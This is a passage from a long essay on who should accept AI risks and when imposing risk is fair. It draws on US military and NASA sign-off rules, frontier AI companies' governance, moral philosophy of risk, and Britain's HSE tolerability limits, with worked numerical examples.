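Forbes explains that users can block the acceptance of a risk because they will be exposed to the danger, unlike the officials buying the system. A military command represents the users, and its spokesperson must hold a rank equivalent to that of the official accepting the risk, whom a more junior officer might find it hard to refuse.

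This is a real but limited check. A command that represents pilots and mechanics also wants aircraft to fly, so its interests differ somewhat from theirs, and it doesn't represent people who live under the flight path. The rule also covers only risks from the system itself, so a commander can accept the dangers of a particular mission without asking the officials who bought the aircraft.

### New hazards in a system already in use

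Read literally, the defence rule meant that whenever engineers discovered a high risk in aircraft that were already flying, the Air Force had to get a senior official's acceptance immediately or stop using the whole fleet. In September 2015 it adopted a compromise that required the program manager to notify the acquisition executive and the users' commander within 24 hours. If neither objected, the notice started an interim acceptance, which typically lasted several days.

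The manager used those days to warn the units flying the aircraft and look for temporary precautions. Before the time ran out, the manager had to request a second, longer acceptance for a stated period. During that period, the manager worked out whether changes to the aircraft could reduce the risk, what they would cost and how long they would take, and went back to the officials before the period ended. If nothing more could reduce the risk, the officials could extend their acceptance for the rest of the aircraft's life.

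If the acquisition executive or the users' representative refused, the decision passed to the commanders operating the aircraft. Each commander could ground their own aircraft or accept the high risk and keep flying. So the users' representative could stop the acquisition executive from accepting a risk but not stop the flights.

Interim acceptance treats silence as agreement, which is weak consent. It would still have been better than OpenAI's handling of emotional reliance on GPT-4o, because senior people would have had to hear about the problem within a day, and permission to continue would have expired.

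### NASA's two signatures

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes one named individual, rather than a committee, accountable for each decision to accept a risk. Members of a group can each assume that someone else has read the evidence, much as the ministry and its adviser did with the Nimrod. But a single decision-maker can also be careless, as Glynn Lunney was with the Shuttle's joint.

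NASA now requires a Technical Authority to sign as well when a manager accepts a risk. This is a specialist in engineering, safety or health who oversees projects independently. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* recommended an independent authority of this kind. The specialist must judge whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. If the specialist disagrees on any of these, the decision moves up one level of management. Even if the specialist agrees, the manager must report the decision to the level above, where somebody can keep track of the total risk.

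The signed record includes or refers to the case for accepting the risk, the assumptions behind it, the combined risk, the acceptance criteria and the reason for acceptance. The manager must also decide how often to check whether the assumptions still hold. A manager may delegate the work but remains accountable for the decision.

NASA also applies these requirements to decisions that people don't call "accepting a risk", such as waiving a safety requirement, cancelling a planned test, or proceeding to the next stage of a project despite known dangers. Each of Mulloy's waivers would now need a specialist's signature and a report to his superiors. By the same standard, an AI company that cut a safety test short to meet a launch date would need a signed reason for doing so.

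Acceptance doesn't carry over from a supplier to its customer either. When one NASA organisation takes delivery of a system from another organisation or a contractor, it becomes responsible for the outstanding risks, including those the supplier had accepted. Its own Technical Authority has to evaluate the evidence again, partly because the customer may have the money or freedom to reduce a risk that the supplier couldn't. If the customer won't take on the risks, it is in effect refusing delivery. A hospital that followed this rule would have to examine a model maker's evidence and sign to accept the risks to its own patients, or not buy the model, rather than rely on the maker's judgement that the model was safe enough.

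### Who consents for the people exposed?

A technical specialist can confirm that a risk is small without having the right to accept it for somebody else. NASA therefore requires separate consent when a decision puts people in danger. An official spokesperson for astronauts and pilots must formally agree on their behalf, and so must their chain of supervisors.

A separate NASA policy (2022) covers a wider group, including the agency's workforce, the public, and owners of property that an accident might damage. NASA must obtain consent from an official who represents them, unless compliance with an accepted standard or policy already establishes that consent. Employees can also refuse work that they think carries an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

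NASA's Administrator normally consents to risk on the public's behalf, and can delegate the job to other senior officials. The Administrator also runs the missions and is responsible for their success. Someone living near a launch site therefore has much less say than an employee working there, who can refuse the work. But the Administrator answers to an elected president, and the arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible for exposing the public. Whether this can replace the public's own consent is partly a moral question.

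The exception for accepted standards would be hard to apply to AI. It makes sense for a familiar hazard such as storing rocket fuel, where regulators and engineers have long agreed on what is safe enough. No comparable standard defines a tolerable chance that a model will help someone make a weapon.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI?

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the models. They share the decision and the internal criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so both bodies normally learn that a risk has been accepted after the decision is made.

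The exception is a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, the comparison with competitors' models. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report, which is sensible because such comparisons can easily raise the risk across an industry. As GovAI points out, a Risk Report also lets Anthropic say that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. But unlike in the American armed forces, a worse rating for Anthropic's own models doesn't by itself move the decision to a higher authority.

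The Trust gained some influence in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, but Anthropic can decide without waiting for them. Unlike NASA's specialists, reviewers can't send a decision to a higher level.

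OpenAI separates advice from acceptance more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership may reject the advice. Under an appendix to the framework, the chief executive or a designee is responsible for accepting residual risks, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts may contribute, but OpenAI doesn't have to ask them.

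The table sets these arrangements side by side:

| | Who advises or challenges | Who accepts the risk | Who can block acceptance | Who speaks for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US armed forces (high risks) | Engineers and users' representative | Acquisition executive | Users' representative, though commanders can still accept the risk | No one under this rule |
| NASA | Technical Authority | Responsible manager | Technical Authority, by sending the decision up a level; crew's spokesperson | The Administrator |
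| Anthropic | Internal critics and some outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | The Trust, in part |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | The board of its non-profit foundation, in part |

The Trust and the foundation both exist to serve a public mission, and most companies have no comparable body. But the people exposed to the models don't choose the trustees or the directors, and neither body has to consult them before a release. Google DeepMind is harder to compare because it removed the names of its decision-making councils from its framework in 2025.

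The release of GPT-6 Astra tested OpenAI's arrangement. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused some of its AI development for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which its framework required a pause while it worked out further safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, after strengthening its protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

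A limit that OpenAI had set for itself interrupted its work. But under the framework, OpenAI's leadership also decided when the new protections were good enough. The leaders may well have judged correctly, but they stood to gain from the release, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Who should set the limit?

Accepting a particular risk is a separate decision from setting the limit it has to meet. The medical director may be the right person to approve the chatbot, but that doesn't mean each hospital should set its own limit on missed emergencies.

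Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven, who study risk management in Norway, argued on economic grounds in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (2012) that companies will generally set the limit on acceptable risk too loosely. They were writing about Norwegian oil and gas, where the rules left operators to define their own criteria. They reasoned that a company doesn't bear all the losses an accident causes to people outside it, so even a rational and well-informed operator will tolerate more risk than society would want.

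Suppose that a safeguard costs an AI company $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $300 million and everyone else $2.7 billion. (These figures are invented.) On average, the safeguard saves the company

1% × $300 million = $3 million a year

which is less than its price. For society as a whole, it saves

1% × $3 billion = $30 million a year

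which is three times its price. The company would set its limit at 2%, and society would want 1%.

Making the company pay for all the harm would remove the difference in theory, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and Anthropic has warned its investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. A company may set a stricter limit to protect its reputation, but only for accidents that people can trace to it.

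The US Federal Aviation Administration sets risk limits for rocket launches as well as for aircraft failures. Its 2020 rules for commercial space launches capped the chance of death or serious injury for any individual member of the public at one in a million per launch, so the company launching the rocket could not decide for itself how much danger people nearby should bear.

A public limit still needs a regulator willing to enforce it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the regulator estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people. Abrahamsen and Aven give a good reason to expect a company's limit to be too loose, but an authority won't necessarily choose a better one or stick to it.

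The best case for letting AI companies decide which risks to accept is that the science is young. If a regulator fixed detailed tests today, they might be useless within a few months, and the companies know their models better than officials do. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements.

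*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which set the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm, from the capability thresholds that most companies use. Risk thresholds are easier to justify because they concern the harm itself, but they are much harder to apply because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. If estimates of the annual risk from one model ranged from 0.1% to 10%, a strict limit of 1% would mostly favor the company whose analysts made the lowest estimates.

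Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. If risk estimates improve, they want companies to use risk thresholds more directly in these decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

A government could set a limit now on how many deaths or how much damage to tolerate, and leave companies to propose the tests. This division of labour is reasonable, and the uncertainty doesn't justify delaying it. Working out what a test score implies about the danger takes technical knowledge, and for now most of the people who have it work at the companies. Deciding how much harm to tolerate is a judgement about values, on which AI engineers have no special authority.

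Someone independent would have to check the companies' estimates, because a company that underestimated its risk could exceed the limit while appearing to meet it. In the earlier cyberattack example, a company that halved its estimate of the risk without safeguards would need to stop only 90% of attacks, instead of 95%, to meet the limit on paper. The true residual risk would then be twice the public limit.

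Anthropic thinks that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. It would prefer countries to coordinate their rules. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes until governments act. The EU's AI Office already has part of this role, since it can overrule a company's decision to accept a risk, but it hasn't set its own limit.

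Governments can also influence a release without setting a public limit. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. The request may have made the launch safer, but without a published limit, outsiders couldn't tell how much risk officials would accept or what would have to change to satisfy them.

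## When is it fair to impose a risk on people who did not choose it?

Suppose a government did publish a limit that allowed each AI system one expected death a year. One company's system exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each, and another's exposes 100 people to a one-in-100 chance each. Multiplying the number of people by each person's chance of death gives one expected death in both cases, so both systems meet the limit. If the deaths are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is also almost the same, about 63%.

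Most people would still hesitate to call the two systems equal. Each of the 100 people faces a risk of death 10,000 times greater than each of the million, and about ten times that of American loggers in a year, who have one of the country's most dangerous jobs. It would also matter whether the 100 were well-paid volunteers or tenants whose landlord had installed the system to save money, whether they could leave, and whether anyone would support their families if they died. A register entry that records only "one expected death" omits these differences.

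### What people put up with

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people accept by looking at the risks they already live with. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value of the benefits, for voluntary activities such as skiing and involuntary exposures such as those from electric power. People seemed to tolerate about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit.

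Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by directly asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that most of the existing risks were too high. Their risk ratings also had little relation to their benefit ratings, which casts doubt on Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. They would accept more risk for more benefit, but choice, familiarity, control and dread also mattered to them. Members of one civic group can't represent a whole country, but their answers show that people may live with a risk they consider too high.

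People may live with a risk without having agreed to it. A family may live beside a chemical plant because it can't afford to move. Workers handled asbestos for decades while some manufacturers hid what they knew about it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the usual limits on deadly risks, such as one in a million, as levels that people accept, which doesn't make them acceptable. Similarly, the popularity of chatbots shows that people find them useful, but not that they have weighed the dangers and approved of them.

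### Adding up the harm

One principle is to choose the option with the greatest net benefit, after multiplying each possible gain and loss by its probability. Hansson illustrates the case for it with seat belts. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, the actual number of deaths will be close to the expected number, so making belts compulsory will save about 100 lives a year. Anyone who refuses to add up risks needs another way to explain why those 100 deaths matter.

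Minimizing expected deaths ignores who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares giving one person a 90% chance of being killed with giving each of 100 people a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the principle requires exposing one person to a 90% risk to reduce expected deaths by 0.1. In a similar example from Hansson, a factory can send its only qualified repairman to fix a gas leak, with a 90% chance that he dies, or release the gas and give 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death each. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him. That is harder to accept, because releasing the gas would kill ten people on average.

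The principle also lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh its damage to health. The neighbours suffer all the damage but get only a small share of the benefits, and the country's net gain is no reason for them to accept the pollution.

### Asking for consent

A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is certain it is worth the risk. Consent protects people from having someone else decide what their lives are for, and it lets them accept dangers that others would avoid. It could also settle the case of the 100 people in the opening example, because a company can find 100 people, explain the danger, and leave out anyone who says no.

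Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk becomes unworkable when a million people are exposed. As Hansson points out, we would all block one another. You could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw the same difficulty for rights. He asked whether my right that you not kill me also gives me a right that you not create the slightest chance of killing me. A cut-off at some low probability would be practical, but Nozick noted that it has no basis in a tradition that counts stealing even a penny as a violation of rights.

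Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose the best average outcome. One rule can allow a risk that the other forbids, so the answer depends mostly on the attitude to risk that the philosopher assumes. The agreement is also imaginary, so nobody has actually consented to the risk.

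### Paying for the harm

Nozick also gave the standard definition of full compensation, which is that it leaves people no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. Compensation is attractive because it lets a useful activity continue, moves the burden from the victims to the people who benefit, and doesn't give every bystander a veto.

When people are compensated for a risk they did not choose, the timing of the payment matters. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under such paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of this injury, so about ten of them will be hurt. If $500,000 would make up for the injury, the airlines could pay that to each victim, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance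 and the victims nothing more. Both schemes cost $5 million, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already had his 50 cents.

Even generous compensation after the harm has limits. No sum can compensate people for their own deaths, and sometimes nobody can tell who the victims are. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, about five because of the chemical, but no doctor can tell which five. The company could pay all 15, which would at least reach those five.

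### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson would accept exposing someone to a risk if the exposure belongs to a fair system in which members of a society take risks, and if that person benefits from the system too. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all get to travel. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone who doesn't drive might put up with traffic because it brings ambulances and food.

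This test explains what is wrong with the Swedish factory better than adding up the harm does, because it requires the neighbours to gain as well as the country. It also avoids the vetoes that make universal consent impossible.

The test's weak point is that it can be hard to decide what counts as the system. Jeb gains nothing from air travel, so his exposure fails the test if air travel is the system. If the system is modern life as a whole, Jeb gains from hospitals and fire engines, and almost any single risk would pass. A company could then defend a careless product by pointing out that the people it harms also benefit from clean water. The test works best if the system is narrow enough for somebody to change, and if it is compared with a fairer arrangement that society could realistically have.

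### Beforehand or afterwards?

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a principle must be justifiable to every person it affects, and it fails if someone could reasonably reject it. Suikkanen (2019) explains the two main rules in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*. People may object only because of what the principle does to them personally, and they can't reasonably object if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Complaints therefore don't add up across people, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death.

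The answer depends on when people make their complaints. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes an example by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of three vaccines. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, Rüger supposes that life with one paralysed leg is worth 8.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
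|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 999,000 children stay healthy; 1,000 whose names doctors know will die |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst prospect for any child beforehand | 8 | 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 | 0 |
| Worst outcome for any child afterwards | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Frick takes the *ex ante* view, which compares prospects beforehand, and chooses vaccine 2. A parent thinking only of one child would choose it too, and the same reasoning applies to all million children. If a child then dies, we can honestly tell the parents that we did what was best for that child, given what anyone knew. On the *ex post* view, which compares outcomes afterwards, vaccine 1 is better, because some children are practically certain to die under vaccine 2 and their complaint is stronger than that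 of a child on crutches. Vaccines 2 and 3 are also equivalent on this view, although under vaccine 3 the doctors would be giving up on 1,000 children they could name.

Scanlon at first favoured judging outcomes, partly because he worried about forced medical experiments. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since each person would have a tiny chance of being picked and all would share in the cures. Scanlon later came to favour judging prospects, and credited Frick's work. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also prefers to judge prospects, because most public policies will eventually kill somebody, and a complaint about an early death would defeat nearly all of them. James argues that the objection to forced experiments concerns control over one's own body, not the odds of harm. This seems right, since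 forced experiments would trouble us even if they were fairly safe.

Judging prospects has unwelcome results of its own. In an example that Suikkanen takes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, 100 labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia. The mine is certain to injure one of them, and the injury is ten times as bad as your pneumonia. If the pneumonia counts as 1, each labourer's complaint beforehand is only

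10 × 1% = 0.1

so you may stay in bed. Afterwards, the injured labourer's complaint is 10, and you should have gone. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a much larger case, in which the authorities must release a hazard either where it will cost one known man in Florida a leg or where it will give each of 40 million Californians a small risk of death. If that risk is one in 40 million, one Californian will probably die, but none of them has a complaint beforehand that comes close to the man's.

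Rüger adds an objection that matters for risk registers. Suppose doctors have identified the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 can't help, and the computer then loses their names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of full health, so vaccine 3 is now as good as vaccine 2. The same children will die, but nobody knows which ones. Frick accepts something close to this result when finding the names would be very expensive. The condition is needed because, without it, an organisation could make its risks easier to justify by not investigating them.

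Frick admits that people's prospects can't settle every case. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 1,000 future miners, which would save about 20 lives. The trapped miner has the strongest complaint, but Frick thinks protecting the future miners should take priority if there are enough of them, and would appeal to general welfare to explain why. Rüger replies that a theory isn't worth much if it needs another principle whenever it runs into a problem. Suikkanen suggests a compromise in which people can object both to the harm they suffered and to the risks they had to live under. A cautious decision-maker could assess both the harms and the risks, and would owe people an explanation when the two assessments conflict.

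### A person scored by a welfare agency

Suppose that a city uses an AI system to score 30,000 people on welfare for possible fraud. It saves the city's 100,000 taxpayers $3 million a year, or $30 each. It also causes 30 people a year to lose their payments wrongly, at a cost to each of $20,000 in lost income, debts and unpaid rent. (These figures are invented.)

The total harm is $600,000, so the system has a net benefit of $2.4 million. It also seems acceptable if we judge it by each person's prospects before anyone is harmed. An average claimant has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $20,000, which is an expected loss of $20. That is less than the $30 each taxpayer would lose without the system. However, this comparison favors the city, because $20 matters more to someone on welfare than to a typical taxpayer.

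Now suppose that 20 of the 30 mistakes fall on a group of 1,000 single parents. Their expected loss is

2% × $20,000 = $400 a year

compared with about $7 for everyone else. The single parents' complaint is far stronger than any taxpayer's, so the system fails. But a city that never broke down its mistakes by group would see only the $20. This is Rüger's lost list of names in an ordinary office, except that here the check would cost very little. The city therefore can't plead ignorance, and its register has to show the highest risk to any group as well as the average.

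If we judge outcomes afterwards, the system fails even without the single parents, because a loss of $20,000 is much worse than a loss of $30. Consent doesn't justify the system either, since a person who needs the money for food can't refuse to be scored. The system also does badly on Hansson's test, because the claimants carry the risk so that other people can pay less tax, and those people probably don't face a similar system that scores their tax returns.

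Compensation could change several of these verdicts. The city could repay all 30 victims in full for $600,000 and still save taxpayers $24 each. Adding an appeals office that cost $200,000 and prevented half of the losses would save another $300,000, so even someone who cared only about the total would want the office. A scoring system without a quick appeal and repayment is hard to defend on any of these principles.

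Compensation can't repair every harm, though. The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, with the help of a scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Some families lost their homes. The government later offered victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a settlement. An agency that relies on compensation to justify a risk should therefore have the money and staff ready before the first mistake.

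### A small chance of catastrophe for everyone

Suppose next that a frontier model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. On average that is 100 deaths. Each person's chance of dying is one in 80 million. (These figures are invented too, and nobody can estimate the real ones well.)

If preventing an expected death is worth $10 million, a little less than US regulators often assume, the risk costs the world $1 billion, or about 13 cents per person. A very useful model could easily be worth more. Judging each person's prospects beforehand gives nearly the same answer, provided everybody gets at least 13 cents' worth of benefit.

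Judging outcomes may be stricter here by a much smaller margin than it was with the vaccines. Vaccine 2 was practically certain to kill some children, whereas this model will almost certainly kill nobody. Endörfer allows that in such cases even someone who judges outcomes might discount the harm by its improbability. One way to do this is to use the chance that there will be any victims at all, which is one in 100,000. The complaint is then worth $100 instead of 13 cents. In the vaccine case, the complaint was about death itself, without any discount.

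Suppose that another product killed about 100 people every year, one at a time. Its expected deaths would be the same as the model's, but it would be certain to have victims, so we would condemn it much more strongly if we judged by outcomes. Many people would instead pay extra to avoid a single enormous disaster. Adding up expected deaths doesn't account for that preference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this method forbids preferring a one-in-1,000 chance of one death to a one-in-100,000 chance of 50 deaths. There is a good reason to be extra careful about enormous disasters. The usual argument for averages is that luck evens out over many decisions, but Hansson observes that this doesn't work for something like a nuclear war, since there may be nobody left to benefit from better luck next time.

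The company's estimate is a further problem. Experts make mistakes, and Hansson argues that for everybody else the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. If there is even a 1% chance that the true figure is one in 100 instead of one in 100,000, the overall risk is about eleven times what the company says:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

The answer also depends on whether we judge one release or the whole practice of releasing such models. James points out that a driver can reasonably ignore the tiny chance of killing someone on a trip to the shops, but whoever writes the traffic rules has to consider thousands of trips. A thousand releases, each with the original risk, would carry about a 1% chance of disaster. People could therefore reasonably reject the practice even if each release adds very little danger.

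Compensation can't help people who have died, and no company could pay for 10 million deaths. Requiring everyone's consent is unworkable, since one person in 8 billion could stop every model. Hansson's test is therefore the most demanding one that a developer could meet. Someone in a village without electricity carries the same risk as the company's shareholders, so the model has to benefit that person too, perhaps by helping to produce cheaper medicines. The hope that such benefits will eventually spread is a weak justification unless somebody has a plan for spreading them.

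The principles do agree about safeguards. If a safeguard costs $100 million and halves the risk, reducing expected harm by $500 million, even the principle most favourable to the company requires it. Endörfer cites an argument by the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk. This argument is close to the British ALARP test.

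### Does accepting the terms count as consent?

The one thing companies have that looks like consent is their users' click to accept the terms of use, and few users know what they have accepted. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by asking 543 university students to join an invented social network. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent 51 seconds on average. Nearly all missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

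Using a product can count as consent to some of its risks. A programmer who knows that coding models make mistakes, and has other ways to write the program, accepts the risk of a bug by using one. A patient who uses a hospital's symptom chatbot because nobody answers the phone has much less choice, and probably doesn't know how often it misses a heart attack. When a welfare agency uses an AI system, the agency accepts the terms and the claimant never sees them.

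Terms of service have no bearing on whether it is fair to impose a catastrophic risk. Consent matters when people can avoid a danger by refusing it, but someone who closes their ChatGPT account is just as likely to die in an AI-assisted pandemic as someone who keeps it. Billions of people have never opened an account or agreed to any terms. Users also can't consent on behalf of a stranger whose voice a model imitates or a company whose network it attacks.

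## How can the people exposed to AI risks have a say in accepting them?

If billions of people can't each agree to a risk, someone has to agree for them. Britain has worked on this problem since the 1980s, when Sir Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into plans for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

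### Britain's limits on deadly risks

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applied the approach to industry in general. It divides risks into three regions, according to one person's chance of dying in a year:

| Yearly chance of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Stop or reduce the risk, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
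| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable |

The stricter limit protects people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The framework combines two of the principles from the last section. Benefits to others cannot normally justify exposing someone to a risk above the upper limit. Below that limit, costs and benefits count.

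HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even construction workers had a yearly risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000. HSE also acts on much smaller risks if they are unfair. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the bottom line in the table. But some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks, so HSE took enforcement action.

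HSE also considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

### Would the hospital have to hire more nurses?

In the middle region, a company compares the cost of a control with the value of the harm it would prevent. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the test for rejecting a control:

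cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for the factor. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public.

HSE designed this test for industry, but a hospital could apply it to its symptom chatbot. In its original form, the chatbot missed 2 emergencies a year. Suppose 20,000 patients use it and 1 in 10 of those whose emergency it misses will die. That would be 0.2 deaths a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 for the average user, which is in the test's middle region.

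The hospital had decided against having nurses read every conversation because this would take them away from the emergency department. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells companies to count any risk that a control transfers to other people. But the hospital could avoid the transfer by hiring 12 extra nurses, enough to keep two on duty day and night, for £600,000 a year. They would catch one more emergency a year and so prevent 0.1 deaths. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, and British officials now use roughly twice that.

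Benefit = 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000 a year

Cost ÷ benefit = £600,000 ÷ £200,000 = 3

The hospital could refuse to hire the nurses if the factor is 2 but not if it is 10, so the decision depends on whether the risk counts as low or high. If 1,000 of the users have heart disease and suffer half of the deaths, their yearly risk is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public. A hospital that looked only at the average user might therefore reject a control that its heart patients were entitled to.

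HSE also wants to see how the answer changes with the assumptions. If only 1 missed patient in 50 died, the ratio would be 15 and the hospital could refuse at either factor. HSE doesn't accept such a calculation as the whole argument or as an excuse for ignoring established good practice.

### Why the limits fit AI badly

The hospital can estimate its risk from real emergencies, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Suppose that the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, roughly the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years. Each person's yearly chance of dying is then

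2% × 10% ÷ 75 ≈ 1 in 37,500

at the low end, and

12% × 10% ÷ 75 ≈ 1 in 6,250

at the high end. By HSE's limits, the first risk is tolerable if it is ALARP and the second is unacceptable. A limit can't settle the question if the experts' estimates fall on both sides of it.

A limit on each person's risk also ignores the size of a disaster. The frontier model in the last section had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people, so each person's risk was 1 in 80 million. Even if that were a yearly risk, HSE's table would class it as broadly acceptable. The limit on large accidents gives the opposite answer. One common way to extend it is to lower the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths:

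1/5,000 × 50/10,000,000 = 1 in a billion

By that standard, the model is 10,000 times too dangerous. But this calculation uses the limit far outside its intended purpose, since HSE based it on one cluster of industrial plants and doubted that it would suit even a burst dam. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that experienced companies misuse these figures too.

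Publishing a limit that includes a probability, as HSE does, would still be useful for AI, because it would give the public a figure to object to.

### Showing who benefits and who bears the risk

HSE's limits don't show whether the people exposed to a risk get anything in return. Researchers at the University of York extended the safety case to cover this with an "ethics assurance argument". Its top claim, which is close to Scanlon's test, is that nobody affected by an AI system could reasonably reject the decision to use it for a stated purpose in a stated setting.

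To support the claim, the author lists every affected group and records its benefits, its remaining risks and any loss of control over its members' own lives. The author must then show that these are distributed fairly. The distribution is unfair if any group bears risks without benefiting, or if the system entrenches existing inequalities.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts this argument at the top of a larger safety case. (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".) Below it is an argument about the whole system in its setting, which for the hospital would include the nurses and the waiting times, and below that are the arguments about the AI model. Habli and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier models concentrate on what a model can do, apart from the settings where people use it. In the BIG structure, the case could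 fail because the wrong people bear the risk, even if the model passed every test.

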